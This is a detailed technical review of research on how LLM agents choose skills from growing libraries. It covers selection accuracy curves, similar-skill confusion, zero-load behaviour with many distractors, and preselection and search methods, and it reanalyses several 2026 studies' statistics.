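Vercel's library held a single skill, so its agent could fail to open it but couldn't pick a wrong one. When several skills have similar descriptions, a model can also confuse them. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) measured how often this happens in libraries of 5 to 200 skills. (This is Xiaoxiao Li, not the lead author of SkillsBench.) The study used two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

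Li's work on this question began with multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model play different roles and pass messages to each other. Turning the roles into skills for one copy of GPT-4o-mini cut token use by 54% and running time by 50% on average, with about the same accuracy. But each of the resulting single agents had only three or four skills. Replacing a larger system would take many more skills, and the model would have to tell them apart.

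### A selector that can't answer "none"

Li describes the selector as a function, σ: H × D → S. It takes the context H (the task and anything that has happened so far) and the skill descriptions D, and returns one skill from the library S. Its accuracy is the share of tasks for which it returns the skill the task was written for.

Each trial is a single prompt with a task, a numbered list of skills and an instruction to respond "with ONLY the skill ID". The experiment uses no harness, and the model does not carry out the task. Li separated selection from execution because a model can complete a task despite choosing the wrong skill, and its success would hide the error.

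The prompt doesn't let the model answer "none", so every error counts as choosing a wrong skill. The results therefore can't show how often the model would have loaded no skill if it had that option.

Li wrote 200 short skills covering eight domains, such as mathematics, coding and translation. Each domain has five kinds of work, and each kind has five versions that differ in how specific they are. A typical entry is "Calculate Sum: Add all numbers together and return the total sum", with the matching task "What is the sum of 23, 45, and 67?" For the main experiment, Li drew libraries of different sizes randomly from these skills and repeated each condition with three random seeds.

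### The fitted curve

Both models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, and about 20% of the time with 200. Li fitted this curve to the results, where N is the number of skills:

```
accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N / κ)^γ)
```

α is the accuracy in a very small library, κ is the library size at which accuracy falls to half of α, and γ sets how steeply accuracy falls. R² measures how closely the curve fits the measurements, where 1 is a perfect fit.

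| Model | α | κ | γ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.96 | 91.8 | 1.72 | 0.978 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 83.5 | 1.56 | 0.968 |

For GPT-4o-mini with 50 skills, N/κ is 50/91.8, or about 0.545. Raised to the power 1.72, this is about 0.352, so the predicted accuracy is 0.96/1.352, or 71%.

Li writes in the abstract that accuracy stays stable up to a critical library size and then "drops sharply", and calls this a phase transition. The idea comes from psychology, where some theories predict that people's performance collapses once a task exceeds their working memory.

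The fitted curve is much gentler than that. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy falls by about 0.4 percentage points with each added skill between 10 and 20 skills, and by about 0.6 at the steepest part of the curve, around 42 skills. A real threshold would need a far larger γ. If γ were 10, accuracy would still be 96% at 46 skills and almost zero at 184. Li's description in the results section, that accuracy "degrades steadily" beyond 30 skills, fits the data better.

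At κ, the model is already wrong about half the time, so κ is too high to use as a safe limit. Li advises tracking the size of a library against the model's κ, which the guidelines put at roughly 50 to 100 for these two models, but warns elsewhere in the paper that κ doesn't mark where the decline begins.

Prompt length doesn't seem to explain the fall. In another experiment, Li added each skill's full instructions to the prompt, in versions of about 30, 100 and 300 tokens. With 150 skills, the instructions totaled roughly 4,500 tokens in the shortest version and 45,000 in the longest, yet accuracy was about the same for all three.

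### More similar skills in a library of the same size

Larger random libraries also contain more skills that resemble each other, so the main experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of similarity. Li's original formula also had a term that lowered the predicted accuracy when skills were similar, but the published fits omit it, leaving κ and γ to absorb its effect.

To separate them, Li gave each skill zero, one or two "competitors" with similar descriptions. With 20 distinct skills, the models chose correctly every time. When the 20 consisted of ten skills and one competitor for each, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. With two competitors for each of ten skills, 30 skills in all, GPT-4o chose correctly 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%.

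Similarity therefore lowers accuracy even when the library stays the same size. Li tested fully distinct skills only up to 20, so size alone might still cause errors in a library of 200 distinct skills.

The experiment may also have counted harmless choices as errors. The paper's main text gives `compute_average` as a competitor to `calculate_sum`. For the numbers 3, 7 and 2, the first returns 4 and the second 12, so picking the wrong one would give the wrong answer. But the appendix lists the competitors to "Calculate Sum" as "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", either of which would return 12. If the experiment used skills like these, many of the recorded errors were harmless. A model that guessed among three equivalent skills would score 33%, not far below GPT-4o-mini's 37%.

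Later studies using skills other than Li's also support the effect of similarity. Zhu and colleagues kept the number of distractors at 50 and changed only their type. Unrelated skills did the least harm, skills from the same domain did more, and skills very similar to the needed one did the most. They also tested requests that needed no skill, and most models usually loaded nothing, even when the library contained related skills. A similar description therefore doesn't automatically lead a model to load a skill.

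Changing the descriptions can also undo much of the damage. *Skill++* (2026) examined a library that grew over time and found that most errors happened because a similar new skill took the place of the needed one, or because generic and redundant skills filled the selector's shortlist. Rewriting each new skill's metadata to distinguish it from similar older skills prevented most of the loss. This is better evidence about the cause than a correlation between similarity and errors, because the library grew just as large with the rewriting as without it.

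### A threshold or a logarithmic decline?

Not everyone who studies skill routing accepts a threshold. Chen and colleagues, who built the GAVEL router, write that accuracy falls logarithmically as a library grows. For this they cite a paper by a different Chen, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), *The Scaling Laws of Skills in LLM Agent Systems*, which covers 15 frontier models (the abstract doesn't name them), 1,141 real skills and more than three million decisions. Its law can be written as

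```
accuracy = a − b × ln(N)
```

where a and b are constants for each model. Every doubling of the library then costs the same number of points. The fit has an R² above 0.97 for all 15 models.

The two accounts lead to different advice. If there is a threshold, a developer can add skills freely until the library gets close to it. If the decline is logarithmic, every added skill does some harm, but less than the one before, and the hundredth does about a tenth as much harm as the tenth. Both accounts are still in use, and *SkillFusion* (October 2026) cites Li's "phase transition".

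Li's results can't settle the question. The table compares the fitted curve for GPT-4o-mini with a straight line in ln(N), fitted to that curve at the nine sizes Li tested from 20 to 200. The last column shows a third possibility, in which the model always finds the right kind of work but can't tell its versions apart:

| Skills | Li's curve | Logarithmic line | Right kind of work, guessed version |
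|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 117% | 91% |
| 20 | 89% | 95% | 83% |
| 50 | 71% | 66% | 61% |
| 100 | 44% | 44% | 39% |
| 200 | 20% | 22% | 20% |

From 20 skills upward, the line matches the curve with an R² of 0.98, about as well as the curve matches the measurements. At 20 skills, the line is closer than the curve to the accuracy of about 95% that Li reports. Below 20 skills, the line fails because it predicts impossible accuracies, such as 117%. But any decline that starts near 100% has to look flat at first, so the flat stretch isn't good evidence of a capacity limit. Testing larger libraries wouldn't help much to distinguish the line from the curve, because their predictions would still be only about seven points apart at 400 skills.

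A straight line also fits points taken from Li's curve with an R² of 0.98, so the R² values above 0.97 in Chen, Yu and colleagues' paper don't by themselves rule out an S-shaped decline. Their account has wider support because it rests on 15 models and real skills, while Li's rests on two models and invented skills. Different models and skills could also produce different shapes.

The last column points to a more ordinary explanation. The full library has 40 kinds of work with five versions of each. If the tasks don't distinguish between versions, a model that always recognises the right kind of work still has to guess among the five versions and will score 20%, which is about what Li measured. Smaller libraries contain fewer versions of each kind, so the score is higher. Li states that each task matches one skill unambiguously, which would rule this explanation out, but the numbers are close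 enough to raise doubts. If the explanation is right, the curve mostly shows how quickly near-duplicates build up in a random sample.

On a similar test, later agents lose much less accuracy as the library grows. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) asked agents to choose skills for SkillsBench tasks without carrying out the tasks. The average precision of their choices fell from 70.0% with 5 skills to 63.7% with 100. Over the same range, Li's curve for GPT-4o-mini falls from 95% to 44%. Like Li, the later paper found that similarity between skills causes more difficulty than library size.

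### Choosing a category first

As a remedy, Li proposes hierarchical routing, which splits the choice into two steps. The model first sees a list of categories, such as "Summation" and "Email Writing", and picks one. A second prompt then lists only the skills in that category.

Li tested this on libraries of 12 to 120 skills, made up of groups of three near-synonyms. In the larger libraries, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from about 45% with a single list to between 83% and 85% with two steps. GPT-4o gained less, going from about 63% to 72%. Oddly, the stronger model scored lower than the weaker one with two steps, and Li doesn't explain why.

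If the model picks the wrong category in the first step, the second step can't correct it. For example, if the model picks "Averaging" for a task about sums, the second prompt lists only skills for averages, and the model must still name one of them. If the first step is right 90% of the time, the whole procedure is right at most 90% of the time. A router could let the model go back or open two categories, but Li's doesn't. It would also be a poor fit for SkillsBench, because it returns one skill from one category and many SkillsBench tasks need several skills.

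The test made the first step easy because the categories were distinct and their names often repeated words from the task. Real skills are harder to categorize. A skill for extracting tables from PDF invoices could belong under documents, data or accounting, and a model would have to guess which one its author chose.

The second step may also have been easy. In the example Li prints, the correct skill comes first in a list of three. If the experiment kept that order, a model that tended to pick the first item would have done very well.

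### When the agent may load nothing

Real agents don't have to load a skill. In *More Skills, Worse Agents?* (Song and Wei, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out SkillsBench tasks with libraries of up to 202 skills, made by combining the skills from all the tasks. The paper doesn't name the harness, but the agent loaded skills by calling a Skill tool and could load none. Song and Wei kept only tasks on which each supplied skill, tested alone, raised the model's pass rate by at least four points.

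The two models failed in different ways:

| Model and library | Only relevant skills loaded | At least one irrelevant skill loaded | No skill loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, relevant skills only | 80.9% | 0% | 19.1% |
| Haiku 4.5, 202 skills | 29.3% | 4.8% | 65.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6, relevant skills only | 97.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6, 202 skills | 81.4% | 14.0% | 4.5% |

Haiku mostly stopped loading skills, while Sonnet kept loading them but chose the wrong one more often. Li's test would have made Haiku name a skill every time, so it would have recorded only errors like Sonnet's.

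Failing to load skills hurt Haiku's pass rate. With 202 skills in the library, it passed only 3% of the runs in which it loaded none. Sonnet loaded none in about ten runs and passed about eight of them, so it may have skipped skills mainly when it didn't need them.

With 202 skills in the library, the pass rate was 26 points lower for Haiku and 15 points lower for Sonnet than with only the relevant skills, an average drop of 21 points. Song and Wei attribute about 14 of those points to changes in what the agents loaded, which they call skill shadowing. They attribute the other 7 to agents working less well with the longer list even when they loaded the same skills, but this effect is too small to distinguish from chance.

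The "shadowing" figure includes runs in which the agent loaded no skill, which were most of Haiku's failures, even though the term suggests that a similar skill hid the right one. For Sonnet, which did pick wrong skills, shadowing accounts for only about 4 points of its 15-point drop, and neither part of the drop is clearly different from zero. The study is therefore good evidence that larger libraries change what agents load, but weaker evidence that confusion between similar skills caused most of the lost performance.

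Song and Wei also assume that the model receives every skill's description, but Haiku may have missed some skills because the harness trimmed their descriptions.

The confused pairs are instructive all the same. One task asks the agent to count coins in a video of a Mario game, and its own skills cover video conversion, image editing and counting objects. Agents instead went first for `video-frame-extraction`, which came from other tasks and sounds closer to the request. In another task, `senior-data-scientist` displaced four specific skills for cleaning data and finding the causes of anomalies. Chen, Yu and colleagues call such overly general skills "black-hole skills", and found that they capture more of the errors as a library grows. (Song and Wei's counts for these pairs are unreliable. They list 51 runs for the Mario task alone, but their percentages imply only about 44 runs with any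 irrelevant skill across all tasks.)

Opening irrelevant skills doesn't always lower task success. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, 42.3% of the skills that Codex opened while working were relevant when it had 5 to choose from, and 5.9% when it had 100, yet its task success rose from 35.4% to 42.0%. Agents may fail more often by loading no skills than by loading irrelevant ones. Loading none caused most of the errors that Han and colleagues saw with up to 30 skills, and Liu and colleagues found that agents with far larger libraries largely resumed loading skills once the irrelevant descriptions were hidden.

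## A thousand irrelevant skills: why agents stop loading any

In a library of 202 skills, Claude Haiku 4.5 loaded none in about two thirds of its runs. Liu and colleagues tested much larger libraries, with up to 1,000 irrelevant skills as distractors when the agent chose skills while working, and up to 10,000 when a separate selector chose them beforehand. The relevant skills were always installed, but with 1,000 distractors, agents opened no skill in about half of all runs.

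### The experiment

The study used 82 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks because the other five didn't run reliably. The distractors came from a pool of more than 20,000 skills downloaded from a public skill market, and every model got the same distractors. None had the same name as a relevant skill, though a few did much the same job.

Three open-weight models from early 2026 (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) each attempted every task three times in each condition. The measure, Pass@3, counts a task as passed if at least one of the three runs passed.

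In a separate test, each model only had to pick skills from the full list and return their names as JSON. The score measures how well the model could recognise the relevant skills when it had no other task.

| Distractors | Recall while working | Recall when only selecting | Zero-load rate | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 98.4% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 91.5% | 12.7% | 54.3% |
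| 100 | 53.3% | 88.7% | 27.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 73.9% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

Recall while working fell by almost two thirds. It fell 15 points between 10 and 100 distractors and 26 points between 100 and 1,000, whereas a logarithmic decline would have been the same size at each step. Han and colleagues found a different pattern in Claude Code, where most of the drop came between 1 and 10 skills, with little change from 10 to 30.

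With 1,000 distractors, GLM-5 opened 20.9% of the relevant skills while working on a task, but named 82.5% of them when choosing skills was its only job. This was the widest gap of any model. Kimi K2.5 opened 40.5% and named 80.7%. MiniMax M2.5 opened 21.5% and named 58.4%, so it also had more trouble than the other two recognising which skills were relevant.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models can still recognise the relevant skills but miss them when they have to choose skills and do the task at the same time. This is mostly right, but the two recall figures measure slightly different things. The selector only has to name a skill, while the agent has to use a step to open it, which also fills its prompt. With no distractors, every skill on the list was relevant, and agents still left about a quarter of them unopened. They probably didn't need some of those skills. The gap in recall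 was therefore already 25 points with no distractors, and it grew to 46 points with 1,000.

Performance also fell by 24 points when selecting skills was the model's only task, so part of the problem is that relevant skills are harder to recognise in a long list.

Recall fell on simple tasks as well as complicated ones. It dropped from 91.9% to 38.0% on the 26 tasks with only one relevant skill, and from 58.8% to 14.8% on the 20 tasks with four or more.

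### Wrong skills are too rare to explain the drop

To check whether agents were opening other skills in place of the relevant ones, Liu and colleagues counted the irrelevant skills that agents loaded on a slightly different set of 86 tasks. With 1,000 distractors, agents loaded at least one irrelevant skill in 7.2% of runs. In 3.8% of runs, the irrelevant skill closely resembled a relevant one that the agent had missed. Typical substitutes, such as `pdf-reader` for `pdf` and `excel` for `xlsx`, may have worked just as well.

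When agents on the main 82 tasks did load a skill, it was usually relevant. With 1,000 distractors, precision in runs that opened a skill was 88.6% for GLM-5, 87.2% for Kimi K2.5 and 76.4% for MiniMax M2.5.

These distractors made agents less likely to load a wrong skill than the near-synonyms deliberately used in Li's experiment. Agents could make this mistake more often with a company's own library, which may have several skills for similar reports.

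Nor does every model respond to a large library by loading nothing, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept loading skills in Song and Wei's experiment.

### How task success hides the problem

With 100 distractors, recall fell by 20 points but the share of tasks passed fell by only two, so a developer who looked only at task success would have seen almost nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues attribute the small drop in task success to strong agents' ability to work around missing skills.

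Pass@3 probably hides some of the failures too, because one good run out of three is enough. If an agent opens no skill in half its runs, and the runs are independent, it will open none in all three only about one time in eight. (Runs on the same task are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure is probably higher.)

The fall from 51.6% to 38.6% also means that skills lost more than half of their benefit. With skills turned off, the three models still passed 29.2% of tasks on average, so skills added about 22 points with no distractors and about 9 points with 1,000. MiniMax M2.5 kept almost none of that benefit, passing 29.3% of tasks with 1,000 distractors and 26.8% without any skills.

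A smaller check on 37 of the tasks covered three proprietary models:

| Model | Recall, 0 distractors | Recall, 1,000 | Tasks passed, 0 distractors | Tasks passed, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.3% | 30.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 43.0% | 59.5% | 51.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.2% | 49.3% | 54.1% | 43.2% |

Recall fell for all three models. Opus lost the most recall but only one task, while GPT-5.4 lost the least recall but four tasks. The skills Opus left unopened may have been mostly ones it didn't need. With so few tasks, the difference could also be chance, but lost recall is a poor guide to how many tasks a particular model will lose.

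In Liu and colleagues' results, the pass rate fell by 15 points on tasks with one relevant skill and by only 5 on tasks with four or more. They argue that missed skills matter more when a task needs several, because finding one doesn't make up for missing another, but these results don't show this.

### Hiding the irrelevant descriptions

Liu and colleagues propose two causes. The first, which they call semantic interference, is that the descriptions of irrelevant skills look like plausible things to do and draw the model away from the relevant ones. The second, instruction interference, is that choosing skills competes with doing the task.

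To test the first, they replaced each distractor's name, description and file location with the repeated word "mask", at roughly the original length. The prompt stayed long, but only the relevant skills were readable. This test and the next used just ten tasks, with three runs per model, or about 90 runs per condition:

| Condition | Recall | Zero-load rate | Runs that opened every relevant skill |
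|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 73.5% | 5.6% | 52.2% |
| 1,000 distractors | 18.6% | 62.2% | 6.7% |
| 1,000, with their metadata hidden | 63.9% | 23.6% | 49.4% |
| 1,000, with the agent told to plan first | 44.6% | 15.7% | 25.8% |

Masking the metadata restored most of the lost recall, so prompt length can't be the main cause. It may still be a minor one, since agents loaded nothing about four times as often with 1,000 masked entries as with no distractors.

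It's less clear that the meaning of the descriptions caused the problem. Masking also made the relevant skills much easier to find, because they were the only readable entries left on the list.

A follow-up test hid one part of the metadata at a time, with one run per task and model, or about 30 runs per condition. Recall was 18.3% with everything visible. Hiding only the descriptions raised it to 63.3%, about as much as hiding everything did, and Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that descriptions are the main problem. But hiding only the names also raised recall, to 43.7%, and hiding only the file locations raised it to 47.5%.

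The meaning of the distractors' entries does not easily explain why hiding their locations helped. A location is a path such as `/root/.terminus/skills/pid-controller/SKILL.md`, which repeats the skill's name and adds little else. With the distractors' locations hidden, the agent could still read their names and descriptions, yet recall more than doubled. Perhaps the relevant skills stood out because only their entries were complete. Hiding the relevant skills' locations too would test this, since the agent could still load a skill by name.

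### Telling the agent to plan first

To test the second cause, Liu and colleagues left the metadata intact and added an instruction to consider which skills to use before starting work. They then compared the skills named in the agent's first response with those the same models picked when selecting skills was their only task. The first response named 39.9% of the relevant skills, compared with 70.6% in the selection-only task. It named every relevant skill in 20.5% of runs, compared with 54.4% in the selection-only task.

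Both versions of the model saw nearly the same text, so the difference must come mostly from what the prompt asked for. Liu and colleagues suggest that, for an agent at work, each skill description acts like a conditional instruction, "load this skill when this situation arises", and the agent has to keep track of a thousand of these alongside the task. They suggest that a selector only has to compare the descriptions with the task. This is their interpretation of the models' behaviour, and they did not examine the models' internal processing.

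*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) gives some independent support for the idea. Mittal gave three older models (o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B) a formatting instruction, then added unrelated questions to the same prompt. Compliance with the instruction fell by up to about 20 percentage points. It fell most for instructions that applied at the end of the answer, such as a required closing phrase, while bans on particular words or on commas were little affected. An instruction to open a skill when the need arises is closer to the first type, because the model has to act on it later.

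But the result of the plan-first test may have a simpler explanation. The selector's prompt asks for up to five skills that are likely to be useful, which encourages a longer list. An agent about to start work might name only the skills it needs for the first few steps. That would fit with recall rising from 39.9% in the plan to 44.6% by the end of the run. A cleaner test would give the agent the selector's exact prompt as its first turn and then let it continue the task.

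The gap also shrinks if we count only the skills that agents actually opened. On the same ten tasks, agents that received the selector's choices opened 50.4% of the relevant skills, only six points more than agents that planned for themselves. So adding a single instruction achieved most of what the separate selector did on these tasks, although the agent still needed the full skill list in its prompt. Liu and colleagues recommend such reminders only as a supplement to preselection, which seems to undervalue them a little given these results.

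Planning did more than masking to reduce the number of runs in which agents opened no skills, but masking did more to help agents open all the skills they needed.

### Three ways to choose before work begins

Liu and colleagues compared three ways to preselect skills: having a model read the whole skill list, searching by text similarity, and combining the two. In the combined method, a model writes a short search query for each ability the task seems to need. A similarity search finds candidates for each query, and the model picks from those candidates.

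With 1,000 distractors, all three did much better than leaving the choice to the agent:

| Selector | Relevant skills selected | Relevant skills opened | Tasks passed | Tokens per run | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.4% | 38.6% | 1,966,000 | – |
| Model | 73.9% | 62.0% | 51.6% | 547,000 | 19 seconds |
| Text similarity | 74.1% | 58.6% | 46.5% | 503,000 | not measured |
| Combined | 81.9% | 67.1% | 52.8% | 554,000 | 41 seconds |

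Small differences in pass rates mean little. With no distractors, a selector has almost nothing to remove, so all the methods should score about the same. But scores ranged from 51.6% to 54.9%, and GLM-5's rose from 57.3% without a selector to 65.9% with a model as selector. The combined method's lead of about one point over the model selector is therefore well within the noise, while the gain of 13 or 14 points over no selector is much more convincing.

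Preselection didn't help with small libraries. With ten distractors, agents without a selector passed 54.3% of tasks, slightly more than with any of the three selectors. With 100 distractors, the model selector raised recall from 53.3% to 73.0% and the pass rate from 49.4% to 54.9%, while the other two barely changed the pass rate. Liu and colleagues recommend making preselection the default at around 100 skills, which the recall figures support better than the pass rates do.

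With 10,000 distractors, the full list was too long for a model to read, so only two methods remained. Agents passed 50.4% of tasks with the combined method and 41.5% with text similarity alone. A search based on the whole task description tends to match one part of the task and miss the others, and the separate queries are meant to prevent this.

Most of the combined method's remaining errors came after the search, when the model chose from the candidates. With 10,000 distractors, the pool of about 100 candidates contained roughly 92% of the relevant skills, but the model's final selection contained only 72%.

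Preselection saves tokens because the model reads the long list only once. With 1,000 distractors, the model selector used about 36,000 input tokens. For an agent without a selector, the distractors added about 40 times that many.

The delay is small for long tasks. An average run took 15 to 17 minutes, so even 41 seconds adds less than 5%. It would be more noticeable in a chat, where users expect quick answers. In one run in ten, the wait exceeded 73 seconds with the model selector and 93 seconds with the combined method. The two methods ran at different times, so differences in server load may account for some of the gap between them. The text-similarity search should be the fastest because it needs no call to a language model, but the study processed all the skills and tasks in advance and didn't time the search.

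### The cost of fixing the choice early

Preselection removed some relevant skills for the whole run. Tasks had an average of 2.52 relevant skills. With 1,000 distractors, the agent's shortened list contained an average of 1.78 of them when a model made the selection, 1.85 with text similarity and 1.97 with the combined method.

Agents' success depends on more than the number of relevant skills on the list. Text similarity kept slightly more relevant skills than the model did, but agents passed fewer tasks with the list it produced. Liu and colleagues suggest that the skills it dropped may have been more important. Text similarity also always returns five names, so agents had more irrelevant skills to ignore.

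These counts don't separate skills that the selector overlooked from skills whose need became clear only after work had started. *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the second problem on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks by calling the programming interfaces of simulated apps. The agent used Qwen3.8-27B, and the harness put up to three retrieved skills directly into its prompt, so the agent didn't have to open them.

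When an agent first needed a skill that the user's request hadn't named, a search made before work began had found a suitable one in 11.5% of cases. That figure is low partly by design, because the measure leaves out every need that the request made obvious. A new search at each step, using the agent's latest thought and observation, found a suitable skill in 38.5% of cases, so it still missed most of these needs.

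Searching again at each step raised the share of tasks completed by 2.9 percentage points on the easiest level and 5.6 on the middle one. On the hardest level, it lowered the share from 57.7% to 55.6%, a difference of about four runs out of 189. The same agent completed 61.9% of the hardest tasks with no skills at all, so both kinds of search may have lowered the completion rate there.

Lin and colleagues blame searches that ignore what the agent has already done. For example, a skill for looking up a passport number is useful until the agent has saved the number, but a search based on the current step may keep returning it. But adding the full history made the search query about nine times longer and lowered the share of late needs met from 38.5% to 34.6%.

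JitSkill keeps a compact record of progress and uses it both to choose skills and to guide the agent's next action. In its developers' tests, it completed 64.6% of the hardest AppWorld tasks. When they fixed its skills at the start, its completion rate across AppWorld fell by 8.9 percentage points. On SkillsBench, it passed 15.7% of runs, compared with 12.6% for the best method that chose skills in advance, a difference of eight runs out of 261.

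## Choosing among 34,000 public skills: what is lost at each step

Most of the experiments so far gave the agent access to a skill made for its task, even if a long list hid it. A user with a new problem may have only public skills to choose from, none of them written with that problem in mind. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, moved agents from the first situation to the second in steps and measured how performance changed. (This is a separate study from *Lost in Implicit Routing*, by Liu, Chen and Zhang.)

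The study gathered 34,198 permissively licensed skills, with duplicates removed, from two websites that list public skills. It tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Kimi K2.5 in Terminus-2 and Qwen3.5-397B in Qwen Code. Each agent attempted 84 SkillsBench tasks three times per condition. The pass rate is the average over these 252 runs, which is stricter than Pass@3.

### Six conditions

In the easiest condition, the agent received the purpose-made skills that come with each SkillsBench task and was told to load all of them. In the second, it had the same skills but decided which to load.

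The third added enough distractors to bring each library to five skills, which meant two or three distractors on average. These came from a search for skills suited to the task, so they were more tempting than randomly chosen skills would be.

In the fourth condition, the researchers added the purpose-made skills to the public collection, and the agent had to search it for five skills. The fifth condition used the same search with the purpose-made skills removed from the collection. In the last condition, the agent had no skills.

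| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-made skills, forced loading | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Purpose-made skills, free choice | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Purpose-made skills and distractors | 43.5% | 37.1% | 33.7% |
| Search, purpose-made skills included | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Search, purpose-made skills removed | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

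### How the agents searched

According to the code repository for UCSB-NLP-Chang's *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, the search ran as a separate pass. A script then copied the top five skills into the task's folder and a new run began, so this was a form of preselection.

The searching agent had instructions to split the task into parts, search for each part, inspect the candidates and change its queries if the results were poor. Each result showed the first 100 words of the skill's text, and the agent could open the whole file, so it could judge a skill on more than its metadata.

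It had three search tools. One matched keywords, another compared texts by meaning, and a hybrid merged the two rankings with this formula:

```
score = 0.5 / (60 + keyword rank) + 0.5 / (60 + meaning rank)
```

A skill that ranks third in both lists scores 0.0159, slightly more than one that ranks first in one list and tenth in the other (0.0153), so the formula favours skills that rank fairly high in both lists. The agent could also change the two weights.

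For Opus 4.6, the share of purpose-made skills among the top five depended heavily on the method:

| Search method | Purpose-made skills found |
|---|---|
| One search by meaning, using the task description | 47.0% |
| Agent with keyword search | 26.6% |
| Agent with search by meaning | 63.1% |
| Agent with all three tools, metadata only | 63.5% |
| Agent with all three tools, metadata and full text | 65.5% |

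Letting the agent write its own queries helped much more than giving it extra tools or indexing the full text. Even the best method missed about a third of the skills, and extending the list from five skills to ten raised the share found only to 68.3%. Unlike GAVEL, none of these methods used a model trained specifically to route skills.

### What each step cost Claude Opus 4.6

Skills raised Opus's pass rate by 20 points when it was forced to load them. The gain shrank by 4.2 points when Opus could choose freely and by another 7.7 when distractors were added, so selection problems account for about 12 of the 20 points. Having to search for skills removed another 3.4 points, and the poorer fit of general skills removed 1.7. With only public skills available, Opus scored 3.0 points higher than with no skills.

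Most of these differences are small enough to be chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 repeatedly on 500 coding tasks, using the harnesses nano-agent and R2E-Gym. The overall score typically had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across runs with the same setup. If SkillsBench tasks are about as variable, the difference between two conditions with 84 tasks and three runs has a standard error of about 3 points, so a gap would have to be around 6 points to be distinguishable from chance. For Opus, only the drop at the distractor step is that large, although the total fall from 55.4% to 38.4% is far too large to be chance.

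The steps also don't fully separate the effects of selection, search and fit. When the researchers added distractors, the share of runs in which Opus loaded every purpose-made skill fell from 49% to 31%. But distractors could also lower the pass rate if the agent followed one or worked less well with a longer list. The pass rates combine all of these effects, which Song and Wei tried to separate.

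When the search misses purpose-made skills, general skills take their places, so the search step changes two things at once. Skills raised Opus's score by 8.1 points in the distractor condition, so losing a third of them would be expected to lower it by about 2.7 points, close to the measured drop of 3.4.

The loss from poor fit looks small partly because this step comes last. By then Opus had lost most of the benefit of skills, and it loaded a skill in only 16% of runs when the collection had no purpose-made ones. The study never forced agents to load the skills that the search found, so the 1.7-point difference doesn't measure how much general skills help an agent that reads them.

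The other two agents lost points at different steps. Kimi lost almost nothing when it chose its own skills and when distractors were added, but it lost 13.7 points when the purpose-made skills were removed from the collection. Qwen's largest loss, 9.6 points, came when it first chose for itself. Its score then rose by 2.1 points with distractors, which is probably noise. Each model also did its own searching, so differences between models in the later conditions partly reflect how well they search.

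### Loading more without gaining more

The agents differed widely in how often they loaded at least one skill:

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-made skills, free choice | 62.2% | 86.1% | 73.8% |
| Search, purpose-made skills included | 44.4% | 69.7% | 65.5% |
| Search, purpose-made skills removed | 16.3% | 37.7% | 54.8% |

Kimi loaded skills much more often than Opus, but the purpose-made skills raised its pass rate by 17.1 points, about the same as Opus's 15.8. Forcing Kimi to load all of them didn't raise its pass rate further (38.5%, against 38.9% with free choice). Kimi seems to be limited by how it uses a skill after loading it.

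Liu, Ji and colleagues take Kimi's high loading rate as a sign that the harness strongly influences loading. They ran each model in only one harness, so their own data can't establish this, but later results from Li and colleagues support it. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a purpose-made skill in 90% of runs in Gemini CLI, Google's own harness, and in 54% in OpenHands. The difference was smaller for Opus 4.7, which opened one in 68% of runs in Claude Code and 74% in OpenHands. GPT-5.5 did so in 99% of runs in Codex, so not every newer model loads skills as rarely as Opus 4.6.

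A lower loading rate can also reflect good judgement. When the purpose-made skills were unavailable, Opus mostly did not load the general ones, while Qwen still loaded at least one skill in more than half its runs.

### Did general skills make two models worse?

When the agents could find only general skills, Kimi scored 2.0 points lower than it did with no skills, and Qwen scored 0.8 points lower. Liu, Ji and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills can mislead an agent and are more likely to harm weaker models.

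That may be true, but the evidence is very weak. The drops amount to about five runs out of 252 for Kimi and two for Qwen. A pass rate of 20% over 252 runs has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, by the formula Li and colleagues use. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 2-point change takes about nine runs of each agent, even on a benchmark of 500 tasks.

These results don't show that the skills were harmless either, because a real loss of several points could easily go undetected. Harm on some tasks and help on others can also offset each other in an average, so *Skill Following* compares results on the same task.

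The 3.0-point gain for Opus deserves the same caution. Opus loaded skills in only 16% of runs, so if the gain came entirely from those runs, skills would have raised their pass rate by about 18 points. That seems like a lot for skills that weren't written for the tasks.

It's much clearer that general skills were a poor substitute for purpose-made ones. The study attributes part of this gap to the benchmark, arguing that its purpose-made skills "overfit to each evaluation task." One task, for example, is to find the flooding days at river gauges in the United States. Its three skills explain how to download the water levels, where to find the flood thresholds and how to count the days, which is nearly a complete solution.

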